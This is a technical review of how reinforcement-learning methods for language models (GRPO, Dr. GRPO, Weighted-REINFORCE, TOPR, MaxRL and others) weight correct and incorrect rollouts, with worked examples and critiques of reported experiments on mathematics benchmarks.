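The difference between the positive-only and negative-only runs is the most secure result. Both runs used the same learning rate and no KL penalty, and the 5.7-point gap on 5,000 problems amounts to about 285 problems, far too many to attribute to chance in sampling the test answers. Zhu and colleagues report one figure per method, without showing how much results vary between training runs, but a gap this large would probably remain if the runs were repeated.

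Zhu and colleagues found only a small difference between the two kinds of training on MATH when the model gets one attempt, and a large gap when it gets many. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also finds similar pass@1 for the two, though it presents this as a contrast with Zhu and colleagues.

The comparison with GRPO and PPO is harder to interpret. The GRPO and PPO runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, while the positive-only and negative-only runs had none because Zhu and colleagues found that they did better without it. They did not report GRPO or PPO without the penalty. The coefficient is small and its effect could go either way, since holding a model near its starting point can limit gains in accuracy but also protect variety. Still, a difference of a point or so between negative-only training and GRPO could come from the penalty rather than the treatment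 of failures.

On MATH, PPO also comes closer than GRPO to matching Weighted-REINFORCE. It ties at one attempt and never trails by more than 0.7 points with more attempts. Most of the large differences are on AIME, which has only 30 problems. At 256 attempts per problem, Weighted-REINFORCE solved 17 (56.7%), negative-only training 16, GRPO 15 (50.0%), the base model 14 and PPO 13.

These counts are also noisy because Zhu and colleagues sampled only 256 rollouts per problem, the minimum for pass@256, and a problem counts as solved if any of them is right. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is one in 256, the problem will count as solved only 63% of the time. Two problems could easily switch between solved and unsolved if someone repeated the test with the same models.

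Zhu and colleagues also sampled from every version of the mathematics model at the same temperature, 0.6. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures work better for larger numbers of attempts, and a model whose entropy has fallen might benefit more from a higher temperature. Testing each model at its best temperature would show how much variety positive-only training actually removed.

The results published in June 2025 include no run with λ = 1, which would be plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. Weighted-REINFORCE reduces the weight of successes to a tenth, but it also drops GRPO's comparison within the group and division by the standard deviation. Only a run with λ = 1 can show the effect of the reduced weight alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) later filled part of this gap. In *RLVR-Decomposed*, the code released with the paper, they list a comparison of different values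 of λ among the additions of October 2025, and they still recommend 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues report that negative-only training got noticeably worse when they continued it for hundreds of gradient steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not. They conclude that stable training may require some reinforcement of successes, and they suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary RLVR. Their practical proposal is more moderate than the paper's title, since the recommended method still reinforces successes but gives them less weight.

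Prompts on which every rollout fails are a likely source of instability. GRPO gets no update from them, whereas a fixed penalty lowers the probability of all eight rollouts. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, there is no right answer for that probability to move to, so the average update is zero and each update is only noise. *NGRPO* (2025), which proposes a different way of learning from such groups, reports that the fixed penalty can easily make training collapse.

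The other limit is the focus on Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics before RLVR starts. If penalties work by returning probability to outputs the model already considered likely, they should work best on a model whose next most likely answer is often right. Zhu and colleagues added a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that negative-only training worked well when the model already suited the task but achieved little otherwise. Other papers, including *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), have since used Weighted-REINFORCE as a baseline.

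### Extra weight within wrong answers

A more recent result also suggests that failures deserve special treatment, but of a different kind. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) starts from the advantages of Dr. GRPO and weights each token in a rollout according to how strongly the final answer depends on it.

To measure this dependence, GRAIL computes the gradient of the final answer's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and takes the length of the result. A few tokens score thousands of times higher than the rest, so GRAIL takes the logarithms of the scores and rescales them to weights with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It limits these weights to between 0.5 and 5.0, and always gives the tokens of the final answer 5.0. It then multiplies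 each token's advantage by its weight.

Pala and colleagues applied these weights to successes only, to failures only and to all rollouts. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Rollouts with token weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (their GRPO baseline) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Successes only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Failures only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
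| All | 58.15 | 58.79 |

Weighting only the tokens in failures gave the best result on both models. Pala and colleagues suggest that the method is better at locating mistakes than at locating the decisive steps of a correct solution. Weights in the middle of the reasoning were close to 1 or slightly below it in successes but higher in failures, and the researchers suspect that the higher weights mark where the reasoning went wrong. That remains a guess, because the weights measure influence on the final answer, and a correct step can strongly influence an answer that a later slip makes wrong.

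The advantage over weighting all rollouts is also uncertain. It is only 0.7 points on the smaller model. It is 3.25 points on the larger one, but nearly half of that comes from AIME 2024, where the model got 43 of 90 attempts right instead of 35. On OlympiadBench, another of the six benchmarks, weighting all rollouts was better for both models. The listed settings include only one random seed, and the models answered each test problem three times. Pala and colleagues describe the version that treats all rollouts alike as the more stable one.

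Even if the result holds up, it does not support making every failure count more. The weights within a rollout average about 1, so a failed answer as a whole is penalized about as much as under Dr. GRPO. GRAIL shifts the penalty from tokens with little influence to tokens with more, and increases it most on the wrong final answer. Weighted-REINFORCE instead makes failures count more relative to successes and spreads the penalty over a wrong answer without regard to which tokens mattered. A trainer could therefore use GRAIL's weights for failures while keeping Dr. GRPO's balance between successes and failures, as Pala and colleagues did.

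## The case for damping failures

Two arguments support giving failures less weight. The first is that training on old data can keep penalizing wrong answers the model has already stopped giving, and this penalty can grow without limit and damage the model. The second is that failures far outnumber successes on hard problems and might outweigh their effect on training. The first argument has much better support.

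### Why penalties on old failures can grow without limit

Log-probability reaches its maximum of 0 when the model is certain to give an answer, so making a success more likely can improve the training objective by only a limited amount. As a failure's probability approaches zero, its log-probability falls towards minus infinity, so making the failure even less likely can always improve the objective further.

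In the earlier three-answer model, A (0.5) and B (0.1) are right and C (0.4) is wrong. Suppose a trainer stores rollouts from this model and keeps reusing them, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no correction for their age. Raising A's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.35 to the objective. Halving C's probability adds 0.28, and each further halving adds the same amount, even when C's probability has already fallen to one in a million.

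With fresh rollouts, the push on C's logit shrinks as C becomes less likely. Once C's probability falls to 0.01, the model samples it one time in a hundred, so the average push is about 0.01. In the stored data, C still makes up 40% of the rollouts, so the average push is about 0.40. Multiplying every failure's weight by 0.2 would reduce that to 0.08, which is still eight times the push from fresh data and wouldn't shrink as C became less likely.

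A runaway logit for C would do little harm if every answer had its own logit, but answers in a language model share parameters, so endlessly pushing on old failures also changes everything else. Le Roux and colleagues show this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* with Meta's Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of 7,473 training problems from the starting model, then trained on all of them without sampling more. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end of training most of the model's outputs no longer contained a readable final answer.

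### Letting old failures fade

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) multiplies each failure's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it, capped at 1. When C has fallen from 0.4 to 0.01, the ratio is 0.025, which reduces the average push to about 0.01, the same as with fresh data. The ratio covers the whole rollout, so it can shrink quickly. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% less likely, the ratio is below 0.01.

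Successes keep their full weight no matter how unlikely they have become, because scaling them by the same ratio would make the model slow to relearn a right answer whose probability had dropped by accident. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight on failures can fall to zero, but not if that weight has any minimum above zero.

In the GSM8K experiment, TOPR reached the highest accuracy of the methods compared. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. Training on successes alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, so including the failures still helped.

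In fact, TOPR worked best when failures carried most of the weight. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline c, each success has a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of 1 + c. If a fraction p of the rollouts are successes, their share of the total weight is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

Le Roux and colleagues varied c on two datasets, one with 10% successes and one with 50%. On both, accuracy peaked when successes had about 10–20% of the weight and dropped markedly once they had more than half. Subtracting the mean reward always gives successes exactly half. For successes to have 15% of the weight on the evenly split dataset, each failure needs almost six times the weight of each success. These shares leave out the tapering, which reduces the failures' share as training proceeds, but they are still evidence against damping all failures equally. The result is closer to Zhu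 and colleagues' recommendation, provided that old failures lose weight over time.

A related experiment on GSM8K supports this. For each problem, the researchers kept only the first success among 64 answers and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. This method helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where the model had few successes to discard.

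### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simpler remedy that needs no probability ratios. The advantage is r − V, where r is the reward and V is a baseline the trainer chooses. Lowering V gives successes more weight and failures less. For language models, they set V to the group's mean reward plus a shift δV, and recommend a δV of about −0.1.

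Later papers disagree about the sign. Decugis and colleagues write the same formula but list the method among those that favor negatives, with a recommended shift of +0.01, the reverse of the original. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) correctly describes the method as lowering the baseline.

With rewards of +1 and −1, as in Arnal and colleagues' experiments, a group with two successes and six failures has a mean reward of −0.5. Setting the baseline 0.1 below that mean raises the advantage of each success from 1.5 to 1.6 and that of each failure from −0.5 to −0.4. The total weight on successes rises from 3.0 to 3.2, while the total on failures falls from 3.0 to 2.4. When all eight rollouts fail, each has an advantage of +0.1, so the update slightly reinforces wrong answers.

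Their main theorem describes what happens when a model with a separate logit for each answer trains on a fixed set of old data until it stops changing. Let μ(y) be the old model's probability of answer y, and V^μ its average reward. If V is below V^μ, the final probability of y is

π*(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V^μ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example, with rewards of 1 and 0, V^μ is 0.6 and the formula gives these results.

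| Baseline V | Final probability of A | Final probability of B | Final probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With V at 0, the model drops the wrong answer and keeps A and B in their original five-to-one proportion. As V rises, B's share shrinks, and B disappears once V reaches one third. In general, a higher V leaves fewer answers, and typically only one is left once V reaches V^μ.

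Chung and colleagues found the opposite for fresh samples, where a high baseline kept the agent's choices varied for longer. Their effect came from the noise in individual samples. In the theorem of Arnal and colleagues, which has no sampling noise, the loss of variety comes from reusing old data.

They also show that if the baseline V stays below V^μ, repeatedly training to convergence and then collecting new data never lowers the average reward. However, a very low baseline slows progress, and one only slightly below V^μ can eliminate the best answer early. They illustrate this with a bandit problem that has 100 actions and a V^μ of about 0.54. Over 40 rounds of training, runs with baselines at or above V^μ got stuck on a single inferior action. Runs with baselines just below V^μ, such as 0.525, also ended with lower reward than runs with baselines of 0.5 or less.

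Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH and updated the rollout-generating model only once every 250 training steps. While δV was negative, training accuracy tended to improve as δV approached zero. At zero and above, accuracy on training and test problems collapsed, and the larger δV was, the sooner this happened. They then ran Llama 8B seven times with δV at 0 and seven times at −0.1. All the runs at 0 collapsed, though only near the end of training, while the runs at −0.1 were more stable.

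This evidence is stronger than most in this debate because the runs were repeated. But the theorem doesn't fully explain the result. With right-or-wrong rewards, every row of the table above has a pass rate of 100%, so the theorem predicts a loss of variety rather than a loss of accuracy. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a language model needs variety to handle many different prompts and overfits without it. Runaway penalties spreading through shared parameters could also cause the collapse, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

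The setting was also extreme. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE has a baseline equivalent to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is above the average reward on most prompts, so it falls in the range where Arnal and colleagues saw collapse. Weighted-REINFORCE trained stably, but its rollouts were only a few updates old and it corrected for the change in probabilities.

Arnal and colleagues report that their lower baseline learned faster than GRPO on this old data and reached higher final accuracy, but they call for further testing. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) separately compared the two methods on seven benchmarks, where the lower baseline averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. The lower baseline scored higher on every benchmark except the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME, where GRPO did better.

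### Reading the lower baseline as pessimism

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a different explanation of why lowering the baseline helps. Lowering it by δ adds δ to the advantage of every stored rollout, whether right or wrong. The extra term trains the new model to imitate the old one, as positive-only training on old data also does.

Cao and colleagues connect this to pessimism, a principle for learning from a fixed dataset. If the data contain few examples of some kind of answer, estimates of its quality are unreliable, and a model that seeks high estimates will tend to pick answers whose quality was overestimated. A pessimistic learner assumes that answers with few examples are bad. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, training with the lowered baseline is equivalent to a game in which an opponent picks the least favorable reward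 function still consistent with the data, and the model does as well as it can under that function.

Lowering the baseline lets them guarantee that the learned model does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. With the plain mean as the baseline, their proof requires data that cover every policy the model could learn. The shift in their theorem shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and with eight rollouts on each of 10,000 prompts it would be about 0.004, far smaller than 0.1. However, the theorem is about how fast the error shrinks and doesn't identify the best shift in practice.

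Their proofs also need a KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues did not use, so the guarantees don't cover the original experiments. The imitation term, which is present with or without the penalty, suggests that the lower baseline may help mainly by keeping the model close to its data. If so, a KL penalty, clipping or fresher rollouts could have the same effect without making failures count less.

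### When successes are rare

The other argument applies even to fairly fresh data. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, argue that on hard tasks the many failures in GRPO's updates can overwhelm the few successes and suppress partly useful reasoning. Their method, Hysteretic Policy Optimization, computes advantages as Dr. GRPO does, then multiplies the negative ones by a number α between 0 and 1. It also divides the loss by the average length of the rollouts in the batch, so that long and short answers get the same weight per token.

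One test of damping failures used TeleLogs, a task in which a model must identify the cause of a 5G network fault from measurements. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved about 20% of the problems after supervised training and before reinforcement learning.

| Failure weight α | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
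| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Ignoring failures entirely reduced answers to 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. Yet this model scored only 0.02 below GRPO, so TeleLogs may not need much written reasoning, and results on it may not carry over to mathematics. The drop in score from 0.82 to 0.72 between weights of 0.8 and 1 is surprisingly steep for such a small change. It could mark a point where training becomes unstable, like the one Arnal and colleagues found, or chance variation between runs, since the table gives one result per setting.

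The adaptive version sets α from the current batch:

α = clip(p₊/p₋, 0.4, 1)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the fractions of nonzero advantages that are positive and negative. If 40% are positive, α is 0.67. Below about 29%, α stays at 0.4, and from 50% up it is 1, which means no damping. Sana and colleagues show p₊/p₋ passing 1 during the TeleLogs run, so the best result in the table came from a run that damped failures only early on.

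Results were mixed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On the version with four numbers, a 7B Qwen model reached a reward of 0.65 after 1,000 steps with the adaptive method, compared with 0.58 with GRPO. A 3B Llama model learned faster with the adaptive method, reaching 0.54 after 200 steps compared with 0.40 with GRPO, but both methods had reached 0.58 by 1,000 steps. If the argument is right, the gain should be largest where successes are rarest. Successes on this puzzle were rarest for the 1.5B model, but there the adaptive method was behind GRPO after 200 steps (0.17 to 0.19) and only slightly ahead after 1,000 (0.23 to 0.20).

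### Do failures outweigh successes?

With any method that subtracts the group mean, the advantages of the successes and those of the failures add up to totals of equal size, as in the earlier group of eight. A hard prompt produces more failures than successes, but each failure has correspondingly less weight. The claim that failures dominate because they are numerous is therefore wrong for these methods.

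Sana and colleagues derive their adaptive rule by assuming that the average success and the average failure contribute gradients of similar size, so that only their numbers matter. But the advantage is part of that contribution. At a pass rate of 20%, failures outnumber successes four to one, and each success has four times the advantage of a failure, so the two groups already have equal total weight. Setting α to 0.4 therefore gives successes two and a half times the total weight of failures.

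The equation for the average update makes the case against failure dominance stronger still. Under Dr. GRPO, a success has a weight of about q and a failure a weight of about p, so on fresh rollouts

successes contribute q·p·g_S = q∇p

failures contribute −p·q·g_F = p∇p

On a prompt with a 10% pass rate, successes supply 90% of the average update. Almost all the rollouts are failures, and the average gradient over all rollouts is zero, so the failures' gradients mostly cancel one another.

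Multiplying failures by α changes the total update to (q + αp)∇p. With α = 0.6, the update shrinks by 4% on a prompt with a 10% pass rate and by 36% on one with a 90% pass rate, so damping failures mainly reduces the weight of easy prompts. This shift may explain some of the gain on TeleLogs, and a trainer could also produce it directly by reweighting prompts.

The claim does hold for methods that don't subtract the mean, such as Weighted-REINFORCE, in which failures heavily outweigh successes on hard prompts.

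### Amplifying successes instead

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) increases the weight of successes and leaves the weight of failures unchanged. It trains models on tasks with many steps. After a poor attempt, the model writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, returns to the step where the trouble started and tries again with the diagnosis in its prompt. Training then removes the diagnosis from the prompt, so the retries are off-policy data, which the model would have been less likely to produce unaided.

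The amplification rule gives every rollout with the highest reward in its group an advantage of 3. It triples any other positive advantage and leaves negative ones unchanged. With right-or-wrong rewards, every success in a group that also contains failures gets 3. Under GRPO, a success gets 1.73 in a group with two successes out of eight and 0.38 in a group with seven. The rule therefore amplifies successes most on easy prompts, although it is meant to help on hard ones.

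Shi and colleagues calculate that successes need to be amplified by a factor of 1.2 to 3.0 before they outweigh failures. They assume that the average negative advantage is one to two times the size of the average positive one. But when advantages are computed by subtracting the mean reward, that ratio is p/q, where p is the pass rate and q is the failure rate, so it is one third at a pass rate of 25%. Any factor above 1 is then enough for successes to outweigh failures, whatever the pass rate.

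The measured benefit is uneven. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, adding amplification to GRPO raised a 1.5B model's score from 0.720 to 0.807, while the complete R3L method reached 0.928. But in a comparison of group sizes, Shi and colleagues report 0.780 for GRPO with the same model and eight rollouts per group. Against that baseline, the gain from amplification would be 0.027 instead of 0.087. Increasing the amplification factor in R3L from 1 to 3 raised the ALFWorld score only from 0.921 to 0.928 and lowered the GSM8K score from 0.732 to 0.721.

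The case for amplification is clearer when the data are old, though the results are inconsistent. On ALFWorld, when the model that generated rollouts was up to ten steps out of date, GRPO collapsed and peaked at 0.389, while GRPO with amplification reached 0.778. But with data up to 20 steps old, GRPO scored 0.742 without amplification. On GSM8K with data up to five steps old, amplification lowered GRPO's score from 0.673 to 0.520.

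### What can still make failures dominate

Successes and failures with equal total advantages can still have unequal effects, because their gradients can differ in size. The same advantage moves an unlikely token's logit much further than a likely one's. As training on old data continues, the tokens in successes become likely and their gradients shrink, while the distinctive tokens in failures become unlikely and their gradients grow.

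In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this imbalance in asynchronous training, where the rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model. They trained three models on 4,000 MATH problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted, no correction for old data | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
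| GRPO with clipping | 37.45 | 30.84 | 45.52 |
| Failures multiplied by 0.2 | 36.41 | 29.61 | 45.45 |
| ASymPO | 36.98 | 31.70 | 45.07 |

ASymPO divides each rollout's loss by its average negative log-probability per token, so an old failure that is now very unlikely under the model counts for less. ASymPO, the fixed weight of 0.2 and ordinary clipping all prevented the collapse, but the fixed weight was slightly less accurate than GRPO on all three models. Here damping failures replaced the correction for old data and brought no further gain, though it meant the trainer no longer needed to store the old probabilities.

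Liu, Yao and colleagues measure imbalance by the size of the loss, which exaggerates it. When a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its negative log-probability doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the push on its logit rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999. Old failures do damage because training repeatedly pushes them down at nearly full strength.

Noise is a less likely cause. If all rollouts had gradients of the same size, the successes on a hard prompt would contribute more of the noise, because each has a larger advantage and noise grows with the square of the advantage. At a pass rate of 20%, failures would need gradients about twice as large as those of successes to contribute as much noise in total. That could happen if wrong answers run much longer than right ones, but a trainer would have to measure it.

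Clipping can also give failures more weight than successes. Suppose a token's probability has tripled since the model sampled it. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, the token contributes nothing if it belongs to a success, but its penalty triples if it belongs to a failure. BAPO, a 2025 method described by Shi and colleagues, adjusts the clipping limits during training to rebalance successes and failures. Raising the upper limit lets more tokens from successes contribute, and raising the lower limit stops the penalty on failures sooner.

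Shi and colleagues also describe a rule in DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that drops a rollout from the update if its advantage is negative and the current model has diverged too far from the one that generated it. They present this as a remedy for failures outnumbering successes, but the rule depends on divergence, not on how many failures there are. It is similar to TOPR but blunter, because a failure's weight drops to zero at a threshold instead of shrinking gradually. Fresh failures keep their full weight.

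## The case for weighting by how rare the failure is

GRPO weights a failure more heavily the less often the model fails on that prompt, while a fixed weight ignores the failure rate. When the model solves a problem in 15 of 16 rollouts, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.26 and the one failure −3.87. *What Broke & Why* treats this as a flaw, because the largest advantages go to prompts where the outcome is nearly certain. *DisCO* (2025), which proposes a replacement for GRPO's objective, argues the opposite, that GRPO does too little to correct the mistakes a model still makes on a problem it solves 90% of the time.

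### One failure among sixteen

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.9375, which gives each success an advantage of +0.0625 and the failure an advantage of −0.9375, 15 times as large in magnitude. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, 0.242, which makes both advantages about four times larger.

| Successes in 16 | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | Dr. GRPO, each success | Dr. GRPO, each failure | Total on each side, GRPO | Total on each side, Dr. GRPO |
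|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.9375 | −0.0625 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5000 | −0.5000 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.0625 | −0.9375 | 3.87 | 0.94 |

As in the earlier group of eight, the ratio determines how much each sample counts within its prompt, while dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the whole prompt counts. Even with the division, the group with one failure has only 48% of the evenly split group's total weight, compared with 23% under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. A trainer who thinks −3.87 is too much can drop the division, but the failure will still weigh 15 times as much as a success on the same prompt.

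In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked these advantages through a GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, sorted its rollouts into five levels of difficulty, and compared the untrained model with the model after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, the advantages of successes shrank towards zero, while failures became rarer and their penalties larger. They call this advantage contraction. It follows from the formula, which gives a failure an advantage of −√(p/q). But the failures' combined weight is q times that size, or √(pq), which shrinks as the model approaches mastery because failures become rarer faster than their penalties grow.

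In their derivation, the penalty for a failure grows without bound as the pass rate approaches 1, but with G rollouts it can't exceed √(G − 1), or 3.87 for a group of 16. At a true pass rate of 98%, the formula gives a penalty of 7, so GRPO with 16 rollouts penalizes such a failure less than the formula implies. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO also severely underestimates the advantage of a rare success on very hard prompts.

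Zhou and colleagues' remedy, CoDaPO, scores each prompt by the model's confidence and error rate. It gives high-scoring prompts more weight and more rollouts, so prompts the model has already solved get less of both. Zhou and colleagues report better accuracy than existing methods on twelve benchmarks. But CoDaPO also changes how the loss averages over tokens and removes the KL penalty, so we can't tell from that result whether GRPO's penalties on rare failures were harmful.

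### What each rule maximizes

On fresh rollouts, Dr. GRPO's average update on a prompt is ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate, up to a constant that depends on the group size. If a trainer multiplies all the advantages on that prompt by a weight m(p) that depends on the pass rate, the average update becomes m(p)∇p. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of h(p), where h is any function whose derivative is m. Choosing a prompt weight therefore means choosing which function of the pass rate to maximize, averaged over prompts.

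GRPO's multiplier is one over the standard deviation, 1/√(pq), which is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p). Davis and Recht (2025) derived the objectives of GRPO and several other methods in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. Its multiplier is therefore 1/p, and it maximizes log p, the log-probability of getting the problem right. The table also includes training for pass@k and two objectives that give more weight to rare failures.

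| Rule | Objective h(p) | Multiplier m(p) | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(pq) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL | log p | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Pass@k, here with k = 8 | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ | 3.8 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| Dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(pq) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Dividing by the failure rate | −log(1 − p) | 1/(1 − p) | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |

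The last row is an illustration, not an established method. With 15 successes in 16 attempts, its weighting would give each success an advantage of +1 and the failure −15.

All the rules in the table subtract the mean first, so they weight that failure 15 times as heavily as a success. The objective doesn't depend on this ratio. Davis and Recht show that averaging the gradients of the successes and ignoring the failures also comes close to maximizing log p. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) updates only on failures when a prompt is easy and only on successes when it is hard. Its weights are very different from GRPO's, but on fresh rollouts its average update is the same up to a constant factor.

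The formulas for these objectives apply to very large groups. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 98%, the group contains no failure 72% of the time and produces no update. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's multiplier at that pass rate is about 3.6 instead of the 7.1 in the formula, and with 16 rollouts this average can't exceed 3.87 at any pass rate. Small groups also limit MaxRL's multiplier when the pass rate is low. At a 2% pass rate, 16 rollouts give a multiplier of 13 instead of 50. Sampling more rollouts therefore changes what MaxRL maximizes, whereas with plain REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

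### Why papers disagree about easy prompts

*DisCO* and *MCPO* (2026) say that GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts too little weight, while *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* says it gives very easy prompts extra weight. All three papers describe the same update but measure its weight against different quantities.

The average success gradient g_S is ∇p/p and the average failure gradient g_F is −∇p/q, so their difference is ∇p/(pq). GRPO's average update can therefore take either of two forms:

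√(pq)·(g_S − g_F) = (1/√(pq))·∇p

The multiplier on the left peaks at a pass rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, while the one on the right is smallest at 50% and rises towards both ends. *DisCO* and *MCPO* use the left form, and the papers that find a preference for easy prompts use the right. Bay and Yearick derive both.

The left-hand form better indicates how far an update moves the model. The right-hand form matters when prompts compete for the same parameters, because it shows how large a gain on one prompt offsets a loss on another. Under GRPO, one percentage point of pass rate on a prompt at 94% counts as much as about two points on a prompt at 50%, while under Dr. GRPO a point counts equally on both.

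Dr. GRPO's weight of pq falls off faster on easy prompts than GRPO's √(pq), although *DisCO* describes it as milder. By *DisCO*'s own measure, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the neglect of easy prompts worse.

### Reliability and search need different weights

Two users of the same model can want opposite prompt weights. One runs it unattended and needs every attempt to succeed, while the other samples many answers, checks them with a verifier and needs only one to be correct.

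Suppose two users each make 50 attempts at a problem, and one needs every attempt to succeed while the other needs only one success. Raising the pass rate from 98% to 99% raises the first user's chance of a perfect run from 36% to 61%. It makes almost no difference to the second user, who at 98% already has a 99.96% chance of succeeding within two attempts. The second user gains more from progress on hard problems, where raising the pass rate from 1% to 2% raises the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts (pass@50) from 39% to 64%.

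The two logarithmic objectives in the table correspond to these needs. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expands log p as

log p = −(q + q²/2 + q³/3 + …)

Here qᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so maximizing log p improves pass@k for every k at once, with a weight of 1/k on each. Exchanging p and q gives

−log(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …

where pᵏ is the probability that k attempts all succeed. This objective also has a simple interpretation in terms of reliability. A model with failure rate q makes 1/q attempts on average up to and including its first failure, and −log q is the logarithm of that number. Halving a 2% failure rate extends the average run from 50 attempts to 100, and halving a 50% failure rate extends it from two to four. Each doubles the run, so the objective counts both as the same gain.

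The other objectives weight the improvement from 50% to 25% more heavily than the improvement from 2% to 1%. The ratio is 25 under Dr. GRPO, 40 under MaxRL and about six under GRPO. So GRPO gives more weight to removing rare errors than Dr. GRPO or MaxRL does, though far less than −log(1 − p) would.

Weighting rare failures this heavily causes practical problems. Training can penalize a failure only after the model produces one, and most groups on a nearly solved prompt contain none. The failures that do appear get very large weights, and so do correct answers that the verifier marks wrong by mistake.

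In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend the log p objective to continuous rewards, such as a program's speed. They treat every reward level as a pass mark and maximize the average log-probability of exceeding it. This suits users who sample many answers and keep the best. On a maze task where the starting model succeeded 0.01% of the time, the model learned with their method but not with methods that maximize average reward.

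Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. All of them increase with p, so they rank models identically on a single prompt, and a model that could solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under any of them. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, neither of which is best for every task. Their argument is weaker for a real model, which runs out of training time or capacity before it solves every prompt. The multiplier then influences which prompts improve, and the two users above would want different ones to improve.

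### Training with other prompt weights

Heckel and colleagues compared six multipliers in training. Three, which they call asymmetric, give hard prompts more weight than GRPO does. Linear-REINFORCE uses 1/p, like MaxRL. Sqrt-REINFORCE uses 1/(p√q). Plateau-REINFORCE uses 1/(2pq) below a pass rate of one half and GRPO's multiplier above it. The other three are GRPO; Uniform-REINFORCE, which divides by the variance; and RLOO, which is Dr. GRPO's rule up to a constant.

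Their clearest result came from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model that solved only about 2.5% of a set of arithmetic puzzles before training. All six methods reached about 74% after 150 to 200 steps. GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-REINFORCE levelled off there, while the asymmetric methods continued to about 80%. Many puzzles still had low pass rates at step 220, and the researchers attribute the gain to the extra weight on these puzzles. Three runs of Linear-REINFORCE gave similar results. Plateau-REINFORCE was also slightly ahead of GRPO when training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where the model again solved almost none of the problems at the start.

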